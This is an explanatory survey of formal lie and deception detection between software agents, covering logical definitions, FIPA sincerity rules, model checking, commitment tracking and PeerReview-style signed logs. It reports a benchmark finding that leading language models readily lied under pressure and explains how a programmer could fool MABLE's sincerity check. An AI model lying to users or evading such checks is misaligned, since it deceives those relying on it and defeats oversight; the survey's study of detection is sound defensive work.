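# Formal methods for detecting lies and deception in communication between agents

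## What lying is and what detecting it by algorithm means

Formal lie detection is the attempt to decide whether an agent has sent a dishonest message, using a procedure precise enough to program. In computer science, an agent is a program that pursues goals on someone's behalf without step-by-step instructions, such as a bidder in an online auction, a negotiator for delivery slots or, more recently, a large language model with access to tools. The word also covers people. Agents that work together have to exchange messages, and a receiver often has to act on a message before anyone can check it. A sender with its own goals may then benefit from sending a message it believes is false.

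Research on the problem began with definitions. From 1998 onwards, logicians and computer scientists published formulas defining lying, bullshit and deception, and by 2010 they had one for lying that matches what most philosophers mean by the word. A definition of lying does not give the receiver of a message any way to recognise a lie.

That gap matters more as agents exchange more messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents run by the AI company OpenAI exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The human investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The number of messages is not evidence that the agents lied to each other.

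### Belief, intention and communication

The formulas use modal logic, which extends ordinary true-or-false logic with operators for attitudes and actions. For agents i and j and a statement p:

- B_i p means that i believes p. Whether p is true is a separate matter.
- I_i p means that i intends to make p true.
- C_ij p means that i communicates p to j, in words or in some other way.

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Operators can be nested, so I_i B_j p means that i intends j to believe p. The position of ¬ matters, because B_i ¬p means that i believes p is false, while ¬B_i p means only that i does not believe p, perhaps because i has never considered it.

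*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) combines the three operators, for belief, intention and communication, in one logic called BIC. In this logic, an agent believes p when p holds in every possible world compatible with its beliefs. Its beliefs never contradict each other, and it is always right about what it believes, intends and communicates. It follows as a theorem that any agent who lies believes it is lying, so the information needed to detect a lie always exists, but the speaker has it.

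BIC makes two idealisations that affect detection. First, its agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, an assumption its three authors list as unrealistic. The logic therefore cannot represent a speaker whose statement conflicts with its beliefs only because it never thought them through. Second, BIC does not represent time. Communicating both p and ¬p is a contradiction in the logic, so a single situation of the model cannot include a speaker who asserts one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday, though this is one of the first things a suspicious receiver would look for.

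### A definition of lying

The definition itself goes back to Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010), in *A logical account of lying*. Agent i lies to agent j about p when

C_ij p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p

Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, illustrates such formulas with an estate agent showing a customer round a flat, and a version of that example works for every case. The estate agent is the seller, i, and the customer is the buyer, j, though either could be a program. The proposition p is "the floor is solid oak".

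The first part, C_ij p, holds when the seller tells the buyer that the floor is oak. It requires a statement and an addressee, so a seller does not lie by dressing like a flooring expert or by muttering "solid oak" in an empty room.

B_i ¬p holds when the seller believes the floor is not oak, whatever it is actually made of. If he is wrong and the floor is oak, he has still lied, even though what he said was true.

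The last part, I_i B_j p, holds when the seller wants the buyer to believe that the floor is oak. Because of this condition, jokes, play-acting and obvious exaggeration don't count as lies. For example, a seller who grins and says that the boards came from Noah's ark doesn't want anyone to believe it.

The formula also rightly does not require the lie to succeed. If the buyer is a carpenter, she will see at a glance that the floor is laminate and conclude, correctly, that the seller lied to her, even though he didn't fool her.

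Suppose, though, that the seller knows he is talking to a carpenter. He can hardly intend her to believe that the floor is oak, but he may still hope that she takes him for an honest man who knows nothing about floors. He then intends her to believe that he believes it is oak, which is written I_i B_j B_i p. In their 2014 paper, Sakama and colleagues define this separately as a lie about truthfulness, as opposed to a lie about truth. In their example, taken from the philosopher James Mahon, a crime boss tells an undercover FBI agent that there are no informants in the gang, although he already knows that he is talking to an agent. The 2010 formula doesn't cover such statements, though most people would probably call them lies.

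### Honest error, bullshit, silence and misleading truths

If one part of the formula changes, it describes a different act by the seller. The table's formula for honest error adds the condition that p is false to the 2014 paper's definition of sincere communication, C_ij p ∧ B_i p. The last row, where q stands for "the floor shines beautifully", is a shortened version of what Sakama and colleagues call a half-truth.

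| Kind | What happens in the flat | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The seller says oak, believes laminate and wants the buyer to believe oak | C_ij p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p |
| Honest error | The seller says oak and believes oak, but the floor is laminate | C_ij p ∧ B_i p ∧ ¬p |
| Bullshit | The seller says oak and has no idea what the floor is | C_ij p ∧ ¬B_i p ∧ ¬B_i ¬p |
| Withheld information | The seller believes laminate, wants the buyer to think oak and does not correct her | ¬C_ij ¬p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p |
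| Misleading truth | The seller says, sincerely, that the floor shines beautifully, believes laminate and wants the buyer to infer oak | C_ij q ∧ B_i q ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p |

"Bullshit" is a technical term in this literature, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for talk unconnected to a concern with truth. The formula doesn't specify the speaker's aim. A consultant paid by the hour may not care whether the client believes the advice, while a salesman on commission who knows nothing about his product cares very much. The 2014 paper adds I_i B_j p to the formula for cases like the salesman's and calls them intentional bullshit.

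With that addition, Sakama and colleagues can prove that whenever i communicates p to j and intends j to believe it, i is either sincere, lying, or bullshitting with intent, and never more than one of these. The message and the intention are the same in all three cases. Only the state of i's belief about p differs, and a receiver cannot observe that directly.

A search for false statements will miss deception by silence or misleading truths. The seller who praises the shine says something true and believes it. Under the full definition, he also expects the buyer to draw the wrong conclusion from it, and he withholds the fact that would stop her. A procedure that tests only whether agents believe what they assert would correctly pass him.

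Under the 2014 paper's maxims, a dishonest agent should use a half-truth where one will do, otherwise withhold information, bullshit if that fails, and lie only as a last resort, as little as possible. The motive is partly moral and partly prudential, since a bigger lie moves the hearer's beliefs further from reality and so is more likely to be caught. If agents follow such maxims, the outright lies a detector encounters will be the small ones and the ones for which the liar had no alternative.

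Unlike everything in the table, deception has to succeed. One agent must intentionally cause another to hold a false belief, whether by a lie, a misleading truth, silence or an action. The seller who lies to the carpenter has attempted deception and failed. The seller does deceive the buyer, even if she already believed the floor was oak, as long as the lie helps to keep her believing it. Sakama and colleagues sketch successful deception by lying as LIE_ij(p) ⇒ B_j p, where LIE_ij(p) abbreviates the formula for lying and ⇒ means "causes". They do not work out the logic of ⇒ in that paper.

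### Heidenreich's review of the definitions

Heidenreich collected the formulas that logicians had proposed and tested each against philosophical conditions, mainly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). There are five conditions for lying: there must be a statement, an addressee, a speaker who believes the statement is false, and an intention to deceive, but the deception need not succeed.

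Of the definitions in modal logic, only the 2010 formula of Sakama, Caminada and Herzig met all five conditions. Barry O'Neill's 2003 definition requires only that i intend j to believe that i believes p, which describes the carpenter case, not the ordinary one. Martin Caminada's 2009 definition is C_i p ∧ B_i ¬p, which includes no listener. Heidenreich also accepted a definition by Sakama that works on the knowledge base of a logic program, on the assumption that the surrounding framework implicitly supplies the statement, the addressee and the intention.

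No definition of deception met all the conditions, which differ from those for lying. A definition must require that the deception succeed and that the deceiver supply some evidence that leads the victim to the false belief. It must not require a statement, since someone can deceive by wearing a misleading outfit. Andrew Jones and Babak Firozabadi's 2001 formula omits intention, and Georg Meggle's 2000 formula requires a statement. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) covers deception by action and by omission in eight separate formulas, but none of them requires the deceiver to supply evidence.

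O'Neill's definition of deception, I_i B_j p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ B_j p, also doesn't require the deceiver to cause the other agent's belief. Suppose a friend has already told the buyer that the floor is oak. The seller believes it isn't, wants the buyer to believe it is, and does nothing. Every part of the formula is true, so a program built on it would accuse the seller of deception, even though the seller didn't cause the buyer's belief.

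How far the test can be trusted depends on its conditions, and philosophers disagree about them. *Logical Definitions of Lying* (Sakama, 2011) found twelve definitions of lying in the philosophical literature to formalise and compare. *Lying and Deception* (Fallis, 2010) reports that several philosophers had recently denied that lying requires an intention to deceive. Heidenreich knew of these disputes and followed the majority. The test's results are a fair guide to which formulas match common usage, but they do not show which formula would be easiest to build a detector on. A definition that fails the test because it leaves out intention might well be more practical, since a program that uses it has one fewer hidden state to infer.

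Heidenreich's review covers detection only briefly. Heidenreich wrote that researchers had considered the question, but "not in a formal way which would allow to apply some detection algorithms", and cited only one work for this, a two-page 2006 paper on using logic programming to detect deception from actions.

That claim needs checking. The review appeared in December 2016, but its newest references date from February 2013, so at best it describes the field as it stood then. Even for that period, it omits Eugene Santos and Deqing Li's 2010 method, which compares an agent's opinions with predictions from other agents. The claim does get some support from Sakama and colleagues, who wrote in 2014 that their own paper does not handle the detection of dishonest agents. They also pointed to Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell's framework for identifying deceptive agents by reading their motives,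 but remarked that it did not rest on a formal logic. So the researchers best placed to turn the definition into a detector had not done so by then. Finding out whether others had, or have since, requires looking at particular methods.

### From a definition to a detector

A detector is a procedure that takes the evidence a receiver or observer has and returns a verdict on a message or its sender. Let s be a complete situation: the facts, what each agent believes and intends, and what each has said. Let e(s) be the part of s that the observer can see. A detector is then a function D that assigns to each e(s) a verdict such as "lie", "not a lie" or "undecided". The definition of lying applies to the whole of s, including the parts the observer cannot see.

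Two sellers each tell the buyer "the floor is solid oak" and hope that she believes it. The first has seen the invoice for the laminate. The second believes the floor is oak after reading it in the previous owner's papers, which were wrong. In both cases the buyer hears the same sentence, and later pulls up a board and finds laminate.

The buyer's evidence is the same in both cases, e(s₁) = e(s₂), and a function returns one value for each input, so D must give both sellers the same verdict. "Lie" is wrong for the second seller, who made an honest mistake, and "not a lie" is wrong for the first, who lied. "Undecided" avoids both errors but gives the buyer no information. A more sophisticated D or a faster computer would not help. An error-free detector that always reaches a decision exists only where no lie produces the same evidence as something that is not a lie.

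The buyer in this example already had the facts. Checking messages against the truth, the method most people would try first, counts honest errors as lies and misses the seller who meant to lie but happened to be right about the oak.

Tests of language models have run into the same confusion. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many standard tests of honesty actually measure accuracy, meaning how often a model's beliefs are correct. When they measured the two separately, larger models were more accurate but no more honest, meaning they were no less likely to say what they believed was false. Most of the leading models that scored well on truthfulness tests readily lied under pressure.

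Evidence that bears on B_i can help. The buyer might find the laminate invoice in the seller's files, learn that he told another customer the truth the day before, or notice that he refuses to put "oak" in the contract. Each of these makes the first story more likely than the second. None is conclusive alone, because the seller may have filed the invoice unread or changed his mind overnight, or his lawyer may forbid all guarantees.

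The other way forward is to rule out situations by assumption. If every seller must inspect the floor before a viewing, and inspection never fails, then the second seller cannot exist, and a false statement about the floor shows that the speaker did not believe it. Such a detector gives firm verdicts, but they are only as good as the assumption about inspections, so anyone who disputes a verdict has to challenge that assumption rather than the logic.

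The receiver also cannot observe the sender's intention, but can often presume it, because people and programs usually assert things so that others will believe them. This presumption fails for jokes, test messages, and language models playing a character at a user's request.

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of rare lies

A detector would ideally be sound, meaning it never accuses an honest agent, and complete, meaning it finds every case of the kind of dishonesty it targets. (BIC is sound and complete in the different sense that logicians apply to proof systems, which has no bearing on whether it can be used to catch liars.) Either guarantee is trivial to get alone, since a detector that accuses nobody is sound and one that accuses everybody is complete. The example of the two sellers shows that a detector can't be both if it has only the message and the facts.

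Both guarantees also depend on what the procedure is meant to detect. A procedure may be complete for statements that contradict the sender's earlier statements and still miss every liar whose story stays consistent.

Many detectors offer no guarantee and have to be judged by how often they err. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are lies. Recall is the share of lies that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-lies that it flags. Precision depends on recall, the false-alarm rate, and the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are lies. People tend to underestimate how strongly the base rate affects precision.

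A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate sounds good. Suppose it checks 10,000 messages, 5% of which are lies.

- Of the 500 lies it flags 450 and misses 50.
- Of the 9,500 other messages it flags 475.
- It flags 925 messages in all, and 450 of those are lies, so its precision is 450/925, or about 49%.

Slightly more than half of its accusations are false. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

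precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The same detector's precision would drop to about 15% if only 1% of messages were lies, and rise to about 86% if 25% were. Sakama and colleagues cite a finding from social psychology that 20% to 30% of human conversation consists of lies, and at that rate this detector would look excellent. We therefore can't assume its precision in one setting will hold in another without knowing how common lies are in each. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate of 5%, with recall unchanged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

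Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides the problem. The detector in the example judges 94.75% of the messages correctly, slightly less than the 95% that a detector would get right by never flagging anything.

False alarms also accumulate for each agent. If an honest agent sends 100 messages, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that none is flagged is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If one flag is enough to exclude an agent, the detector will eventually exclude nearly everyone. In a large agent system, 70,000 honest messages would produce about 3,500 false accusations at the same rate.

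Calculating these numbers requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which messages were lies. In the flat example, somebody would have to know what each seller believed, and a person who labels the messages afterwards faces the same ambiguity as the buyer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have examples of AI behaviour that they can confidently label deceptive or honest, and that the workarounds proposed so far seem insufficient on their own. If they are right, a published recall of 90% for an AI deception detector may be unreliable, because the labels used to calculate it may be wrong.

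## The sincerity condition in agent communication languages

A detector can produce definite results if its designer can assume that certain situations never arise. The people who designed the first standard languages for software agents similarly assumed that agents would not lie, by making honesty part of the definition of a message.

An agent communication language is a set of message types with agreed meanings, intended to let programs from different companies work together. KQML came from a knowledge-sharing project run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in the early 1990s. FIPA-ACL came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a non-profit association. Both languages treat sending a message as an action. In 1979, Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault described utterances the way planning programs describe other actions, by what must be true beforehand and what should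 be true afterwards. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) recounts how the designers of KQML and FIPA-ACL adopted this scheme. For a statement of fact, the main precondition is that the sender believes it.

### What FIPA's "inform" requires

FIPA's message type for stating a fact is "inform". FIPA (2002) defines it with two formulas. When agent i informs agent j that p:

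- Feasibility precondition: B_i p ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j p ∨ Uif_j p)
- Rational effect: B_j p

Bif_j p is short for B_j p ∨ B_j ¬p and means that j either believes p or believes its negation. U_j p means that j is unsure about p but thinks it more likely than not, and Uif_j p is short for U_j p ∨ U_j ¬p.

The first part of the precondition, B_i p, is the sincerity condition. A seller's program may inform a buyer's program that the floor is solid oak only if it believes that the floor is solid oak.

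The rest of the precondition prevents pointless messages. If the seller's program believes that the buyer's program already has a view about the floor, "inform" is the wrong message type. FIPA provides "confirm" for telling a receiver that p is true when it considers p likely but is not sure of it, and "disconfirm" for telling a receiver that something it believes or suspects is false. Both require the sender to believe what it tells the receiver.

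The rational effect is what the sender wants to achieve. The FIPA standard doesn't guarantee this effect, but an agent that chooses to send the message must intend it, which adds I_i B_j p to the conditions on the sender. A proper "inform" therefore includes C_ij p ∧ B_i p ∧ I_i B_j p. Lies and bullshit both violate the sincerity condition, B_i p, and replacing it with B_i ¬p gives the definition of a lie.

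Under these rules, an honest agent can still keep its belief about p secret by sending a "refuse" message when another agent asks whether p is true. In a footnote, FIPA concedes that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and places such cases outside the scope of the specification.

The FIPA specification is less clear about what the receiver should conclude. It entitles a receiver of "inform" to believe that the sender believes p. Whether the receiver also comes to believe p depends, under the same specification, on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. These provisions are hard to reconcile, because a receiver that believes the sender believes p has already accepted that the sender is sincere. The formal annex goes further and makes it a valid formula that any agent observing a message believes its lasting preconditions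 held, so an agent that reasoned strictly by that formula could never suspect a lie.

### Conformance as a property of a program

The sincerity condition helps a suspicious receiver only if someone can check that senders follow it. FIPA conceded in its 1997 specification, which Wooldridge and colleagues quote, that showing this for a given agent "is not a problem which has been solved".

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, turned the question into a mathematical one: could an independent observer determine whether an agent conforms? For n agents his framework has 2n + 4 parts. There are n programs and n sets of local states, where a local state is everything the program has in memory together with its current position in the code. The remaining four are the language the agents send messages in, a second language for stating conditions, and an interpretation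 for each. The first interpretation turns a message m into a condition cond(m), so that "i informs j that p" becomes B_i p. The second gives, for any condition c, the set Sat(c) of local states in which c holds. Agent i's program then conforms if

for every message m and every state ℓ in which the program can send m, ℓ ∈ Sat(cond(m)).

A checker needs the program because the definition covers every state from which the program could send the message. A receiver sees only the message, which the program can send from a state inside or outside Sat(B_i p).

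The checker also needs Sat, which is a problem for FIPA-ACL. For a condition such as x = 5, the set contains the states in which the variable x has the value 5, but no comparable rule picks out the states in which an arbitrary Java program believes that the floor is oak. Wooldridge (1999) argues in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* that such a rule is missing because nobody yet understood how to attribute FIPA's kind of mental states to programs. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming*, which concerns AgentSpeak, a language for writing agents, reports that several researchers had reached the same conclusion about message definitions based on mental states in general.

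Even if someone supplied the missing rule, the check could still take a lot of computation or be impossible. FIPA states its conditions in a logic that combines belief and intention with quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"). This logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly answer every question in it. Wooldridge therefore built two simpler frameworks in 1998, one using ordinary propositional logic and one adding an operator for knowledge, in which checking is possible and co-NP-complete. For problems in this class, a single counterexample is quick to confirm, but every known method of proving that there are none can take exponential time. An agent that reasons about just 30 independent yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ combinations to consider, or about a billion. In practice, good solvers avoid examining most of them, but they aren't guaranteed to.

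### Replacing belief with knowledge

Wooldridge's 1999 paper proposes a small language of its own in which Sat is well defined, because it replaces belief with a notion of knowledge from the theory of distributed systems. Agent i knows p in a situation if p holds in every situation in which i's program would be in exactly the same local state. The rule for "inform" becomes

do_i(inform_ij(p)) ⇒ K_i p

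where do_i means that i performs the action and K_i p means that i knows p.

Wooldridge illustrates it with an eight-line program. The program sets x to 5, jumps over a line that would inform j that x is not 5, promises not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7, adds 1 to x until it exceeds 6, and then informs j that x is greater than 6. To show that the program conforms, one has to prove that it never reaches the skipped line with x equal to 5, and that x is 7 by the time of the last message. Simply searching the text for false statements might flag the skipped line. Wooldridge describes the proof as straightforward but somewhat lengthy.

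The change from belief to knowledge also makes the rule stricter than sincerity, because knowledge of this kind is always true. A program knows something only if it holds in every situation that matches the program's local state, and the actual situation is one of these. The seller who honestly believed the previous owner's papers therefore violates the rule when he says the floor is oak, as the liar does. The papers could be wrong, and he would be in the same state if the floor were laminate, so he doesn't know that it is oak. A program that passes Wooldridge's test never makes a false statement with "inform", but failing the test doesn't show whether a program is dishonest, mistaken or badly informed.

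### MABLE, a checker that runs

Wooldridge and colleagues returned to using belief in 2006 with MABLE, a programming language in which each agent keeps an explicit list of what it believes, desires and intends. Whether agent1 believes a = 10 can be checked by looking in that list. The developer also writes claims about the system, and a program called a model checker tests each claim against every possible run. If it finds a run in which a claim fails, it stops and prints that run as a counterexample.

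The sincerity claim for one message is that, at every moment, if agent1's next action is to inform agent2 that a = 10, then agent1 believes that a = 10. The claim held in the test system, where two agents each hold three beliefs and choose at random which one to send. When the researchers deleted the line that gave agent1 its belief about a but left the message in place, the claim failed. By the definitions used here, the altered agent bullshits rather than lies, because it has no belief about a.

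MABLE's claims can also refer to intentions, so a developer could write out the three-part definition of lying and have the model checker search for a run that satisfies it. This qualifies Heidenreich's remark that nobody had treated the question in a form suited to detection algorithms. The tools to do so existed ten years before the review appeared, although Wooldridge and colleagues presented them as a way to test compliance with a language standard and didn't test for lies.

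Developers can use MABLE both to check sincerity and to enforce it. If they make belief a precondition of "inform", an agent that tries to send something it doesn't believe has to wait until it does, possibly forever. If they switch the precondition off, the agent sends the message whether or not it believes it. Wooldridge and colleagues expect this to be the usual case in applications.

This method is sound and complete for insincere statements on any system it can handle, because the model checker examines every run and takes the agents' beliefs directly from the belief lists instead of inferring them. It avoids the problem of the two sellers because the checker has evidence that the buyer lacked. However, the method requires demanding conditions.

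The system must be finite and closed. A MABLE program can't take outside input while it runs, so the developer has to model the environment as another agent. The larger of the paper's two case studies, an auction-like protocol for allocating tasks, has about 250 lines of code, one manager and two bidders. Each bidder has one of three capacities and one of five minimum rewards, which makes 225 possible starting positions. Ten one-byte variables would allow about 10²⁴ combinations of values. Wooldridge and colleagues abandoned a Java-like design because they expected it to have so many states that checking would almost certainly be impossible.

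The check also assumes that an agent's belief list matches what its program acts on. In MABLE, a programmer can add a belief with one statement and remove it with another. To get a lying agent past the model checker, a programmer could add the belief that the floor is oak just before the message and remove it just after, while the rest of the program set prices as if the floor were laminate. The sincerity claim would still hold in every run. The check is a good way to catch mistakes when the programmer has no reason to cheat, but if an opponent wrote the program, it tests only whether the belief list is consistent with the messages.

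A language-model agent has no such list. Its program consists largely of numerical weights, and nothing marks which of them amount to a belief about the floor.

### Private beliefs and public statements

A receiver in an open market usually can't inspect the sender's program. Research on dialogues between agents makes the resulting problem easy to state. In *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue*, Parsons and Sklar describe each agent by a set Σ of its beliefs and a commitment store CS of everything it has uttered. In their earlier work, Σ stays fixed during a conversation while CS grows.

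Sklar, Parsons and Davies (2005), in *When Is It Okay to Lie?*, use agent dialogues to study when an agent may acceptably say something that contradicts its beliefs. They also draw on cases of lying among people and animals, and so consider situations that FIPA had left out of scope. An utterance that contradicts the speaker's beliefs is a statement in CS that conflicts with Σ. Anyone following the conversation can compile CS, but only the speaker has Σ.

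Suppose the seller's beliefs, Σ, include "the floor is laminate", but his program asserts that the floor is oak. The buyer's program can add "the floor is oak" to its copy of the seller's commitment store, CS, and check it against his earlier statements. If he previously told her that the floor was laminate, the check finds a contradiction, and she has grounds to ask which statement he believes. If he has always said it was oak, CS is consistent and the check does not reveal the lie.

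### Public commitments

Munindar Singh argued in 1998 that the standards had chosen the wrong foundation, and he called for a social semantics instead. Wooldridge and colleagues summarise this as the view that a message's meaning is the observable and verifiable change it makes to the relationships between agents. In 1999 Mahadevan Venkatraman and Singh applied the idea to compliance checking by defining messages through public commitments. The commitment Commit(i, j, r, u) means that i owes j the outcome u if r happens. It exists because of what i has said and done in public, regardless of what i privately believes.

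Suppose the buyer has her agent b order a floor inspection from an inspector's agent m. The agents send both the payment and the report as messages, using three message types the parties have agreed on in advance. An "offer" from m creates Commit(m, b, b pays €200 by day 3, m sends a report by day 5). A "pay" message from b meets the condition, so m is unconditionally committed to sending the report. A "report" message from m fulfills that commitment.

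| Day | Message | What an observer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m to b: offer | m owes a report by day 5 if b pays by day 3 |
| 2 | b to m: pay €200 | m owes a report by day 5 |
| 5 | none | the deadline passes and m is in violation |

The observer needs a list of open commitments and a clock. It updates the list with each message and, at each deadline, marks as violated every unconditional commitment that the debtor has not settled. If b had not paid by day 3, the offer would have lapsed and m's silence on day 5 would not have been a violation. Anyone who knows the three rules and sees all the messages will reach the same verdict, without access to m's program or a theory of what m believes. The record must be complete and genuine, however. For example, m may claim that it sent the report and that b deleted it, and tamper-evident logs can help settle such a dispute.

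The verdict, however, concerns only whether the agent met a commitment, and an agent can fail to do so for innocent reasons. If the inspector intended to deliver on day 1 but his server failed, he violated his commitment without lying.

The inspector can also lie without violating any commitment. Suppose he takes the €200, never visits the flat, and on day 4 reports that the floor is solid oak, although he has seen the invoice for the laminate. He owed a report and sent one, so the observer marks the commitment as fulfilled. The observer would also find no violation if an inspector made the offer insincerely, with no intention of delivering, but then sent a proper report because he feared a bad review.

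A stricter protocol could close part of the gap by having every report also commit the inspector to its being true. The invented report then becomes a violation once a second inspector lifts a board and finds the report false, and the buyer can claim her money back without proving what the first inspector believed. But this brings back the weakness of checking statements against the facts, because a careful inspector who mistakes a good laminate for oak is now in breach too. That may be acceptable for refunds, as it is with an ordinary product guarantee, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to hire the inspector again.

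## Signed message logs that prove contradictions

An observer who checks public commitments needs a record that no party can alter or deny, and cryptography can supply one. It can also expose equivocation, where a sender tells different receivers incompatible things and no single receiver can notice.

Suppose the seller's agent tells the buyer's agent that the floor is solid oak, to raise the price, and tells an insurer's agent that it is laminate, to lower the premium. Neither receiver sees anything wrong. If they compare the messages they received, they find the contradiction, but the seller's agent can deny saying "laminate", and the buyer's agent can't tell whether the seller's agent or the insurer's agent is lying.

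Digital signatures settle the dispute. The seller's agent keeps a private key secret and shares a public key with everyone. It computes a signature from the private key and the text of a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. Once the buyer's agent holds validly signed messages saying "flat 4, floor, 1 June: oak" and "flat 4, floor, 1 June: laminate", it can show both to a court or a marketplace, which can check the signatures without having to trust the buyer or the insurer.

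The pair proves that the seller's agent made both statements, but not that either was a lie. If the agent's beliefs were consistent and didn't change between the two messages, at least one message was insincere, though the signatures don't show which, or whether it was a lie or bullshit. If the agent found the laminate invoice between the messages, both may have been sincere. A marketplace can avoid having to judge sincerity by requiring any agent that changes its answer to send a correction to everyone who received the old one. A contradiction with no correction then breaks the rule, whatever the agent believed.

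### How PeerReview works

Signatures help only if the receivers compare the signed messages they hold. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that automates this comparison and also checks the sender's behaviour. The system monitors computers, called nodes, that belong to different organisations and should each run an agreed program. A node is correct if it runs that program and faulty if it does not, whether the cause is a dishonest operator, an intruder or a hardware failure.

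In the flat example, suppose the agreed program stores any delivery note that a flooring supplier sends and answers questions about the floor with the material listed on the note. The supplier's note lists laminate, but the seller has altered his copy of the program so that buyers get the answer "oak".

Every node keeps a log of its inputs and outputs, including all messages, with occasional snapshots of its program's state. Entry k has a sequence number s_k, a type t_k, such as "sent" or "received", and content c_k. The node also computes

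h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k))

where ‖ joins pieces of text and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short number in such a way that nobody can in practice find two texts with the same number. Since each hash includes the one before it, changing an early entry changes every later hash.

A node attaches an authenticator to each message it sends. The authenticator is the node's signature on the pair (s_k, h_k), and it commits the node to entry k and everything earlier in the log. The receiver logs the message and returns an acknowledgment with its own authenticator. The supplier therefore holds the seller's signed receipt for the delivery note, and the seller can't delete the note from his log undetected. He also can't invent a note that says oak, because the log entry for a received message must include the sender's authenticator.

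The seller might instead keep two logs, one to show the buyer and one to show the insurer. To prevent this, nodes forward the authenticators they receive to the sender's witnesses, which are other nodes assigned to check it. Each witness takes the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and demands every log entry between them. The entries from a single log form one chain that fits all the authenticators the seller has signed, but if he keeps two logs, no such chain exists and his signatures prove the tampering. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a server with ten units of storage grants five to one client and eight to another, and each grant looks fine to the client that receives it.

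Finally, the witness replays the log. It starts its own copy of the agreed program (the reference implementation) from a snapshot, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with those in the log. After the delivery note and the buyer's question, the reference implementation outputs "laminate", but the answer in the seller's log is "oak". The witness can send the relevant part of the log to any other node, which can repeat the check.

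Unlike MABLE's model checker, PeerReview examines only the run that took place. It can therefore handle large programs and outside input, but it finds a fault only after the fault has affected someone.

The replay only checks that the seller's messages match the agreed program's output, so it can miss contradictions. If the program sent "oak" to buyers and "laminate" to insurers, and the seller logged both messages honestly, PeerReview would pass him. For systems with written rules, Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that auditors could instead check the log directly against the rules. A rule against contradictory answers would catch this seller.

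### Guarantees, assumptions and cost

PeerReview has two verdicts against a node. "Exposed" means another node has proof of misbehaviour, and "suspected" means the node has not yet responded to something. A suspected node can clear itself by responding.

The guarantees depend on two definitions. A node is detectably faulty if it breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, directly or through a chain of messages. It is detectably ignorant if it never acknowledges a message that a correct node sent it. Haeberlen and colleagues then guarantee:

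- Completeness: every correct node eventually suspects each detectably ignorant node forever. If node i is detectably faulty because of a message m, every correct node eventually exposes, or forever suspects, i or one of its faulty accomplices, meaning nodes whose own messages followed from m.
- Accuracy: no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever.

Accuracy here means soundness with respect to protocol breaches. The system can satisfy the completeness guarantee by catching an accomplice instead of the original culprit, and the guarantee sets no deadline. In practice, the detection delay depends mostly on how often witnesses audit, which was every ten seconds in the experiments.

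Both guarantees rest on assumptions:

- The part of each program under audit is deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs always give the same outputs.
- A message between correct nodes eventually arrives if the sender keeps resending it.
- Nobody can forge a correct node's signature or defeat the hash function, and each key belongs to one known identity. Otherwise an exposed node could return under a new name.
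- Witnesses have the reference implementation and can start it from a snapshot.
- For every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

If only the last assumption fails, PeerReview may miss faults, but it still won't accuse a correct node.

Haeberlen and colleagues measured the overhead on three applications: a file server, a video-streaming network and an email service called ePOST. Signing and checking added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request and reply, a delay that is significant within one building but hardly matters over the internet. With two witnesses per server, the file servers' throughput fell to about a third, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. Five witnesses per node raised ePOST's average network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. The logs grew by 14.4 megabytes per node per hour.

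For the full guarantee, the number of witnesses has to grow with the network. The PeerReview paper estimates that ePOST could support about 130 nodes on 2007 home broadband if up to 10% of them were faulty. It estimates more than 10,000 if users accepted a one-in-a-million chance of an all-faulty witness set and the same chance of missing any given fault.

### Which faults any such system can detect

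Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009), in *The Fault Detection Problem*, asked what any detector could achieve with only signed messages as evidence. Let C be a group of correct nodes that pool their evidence, S the set of nodes under suspicion, and N the set of all nodes. Z⁺ is what C can prove about messages that nodes sent or received, and Z± adds what C would know about messages that nodes did not send or receive. π(Z, X) is the set of possible histories consistent with Z in which every node in X follows its program. Each fault then belongs to exactly one of four classes.

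| Class | Condition | Example | Detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | π(Z±, N) ≠ ∅ | An inspector invents a report that fits everything the others have seen | No |
| Ambiguous | π(Z±, N) = ∅ but π(Z±, C ∪ S) ≠ ∅ | Someone is at fault, but perhaps nobody in S | No |
| Omission | π(Z±, C ∪ S) = ∅ but π(Z⁺, C ∪ S) ≠ ∅ | An inspector never sends a report he owes | Yes |
| Commission | π(Z⁺, C ∪ S) = ∅ | A seller signs two messages that no correct seller would both send | Yes |

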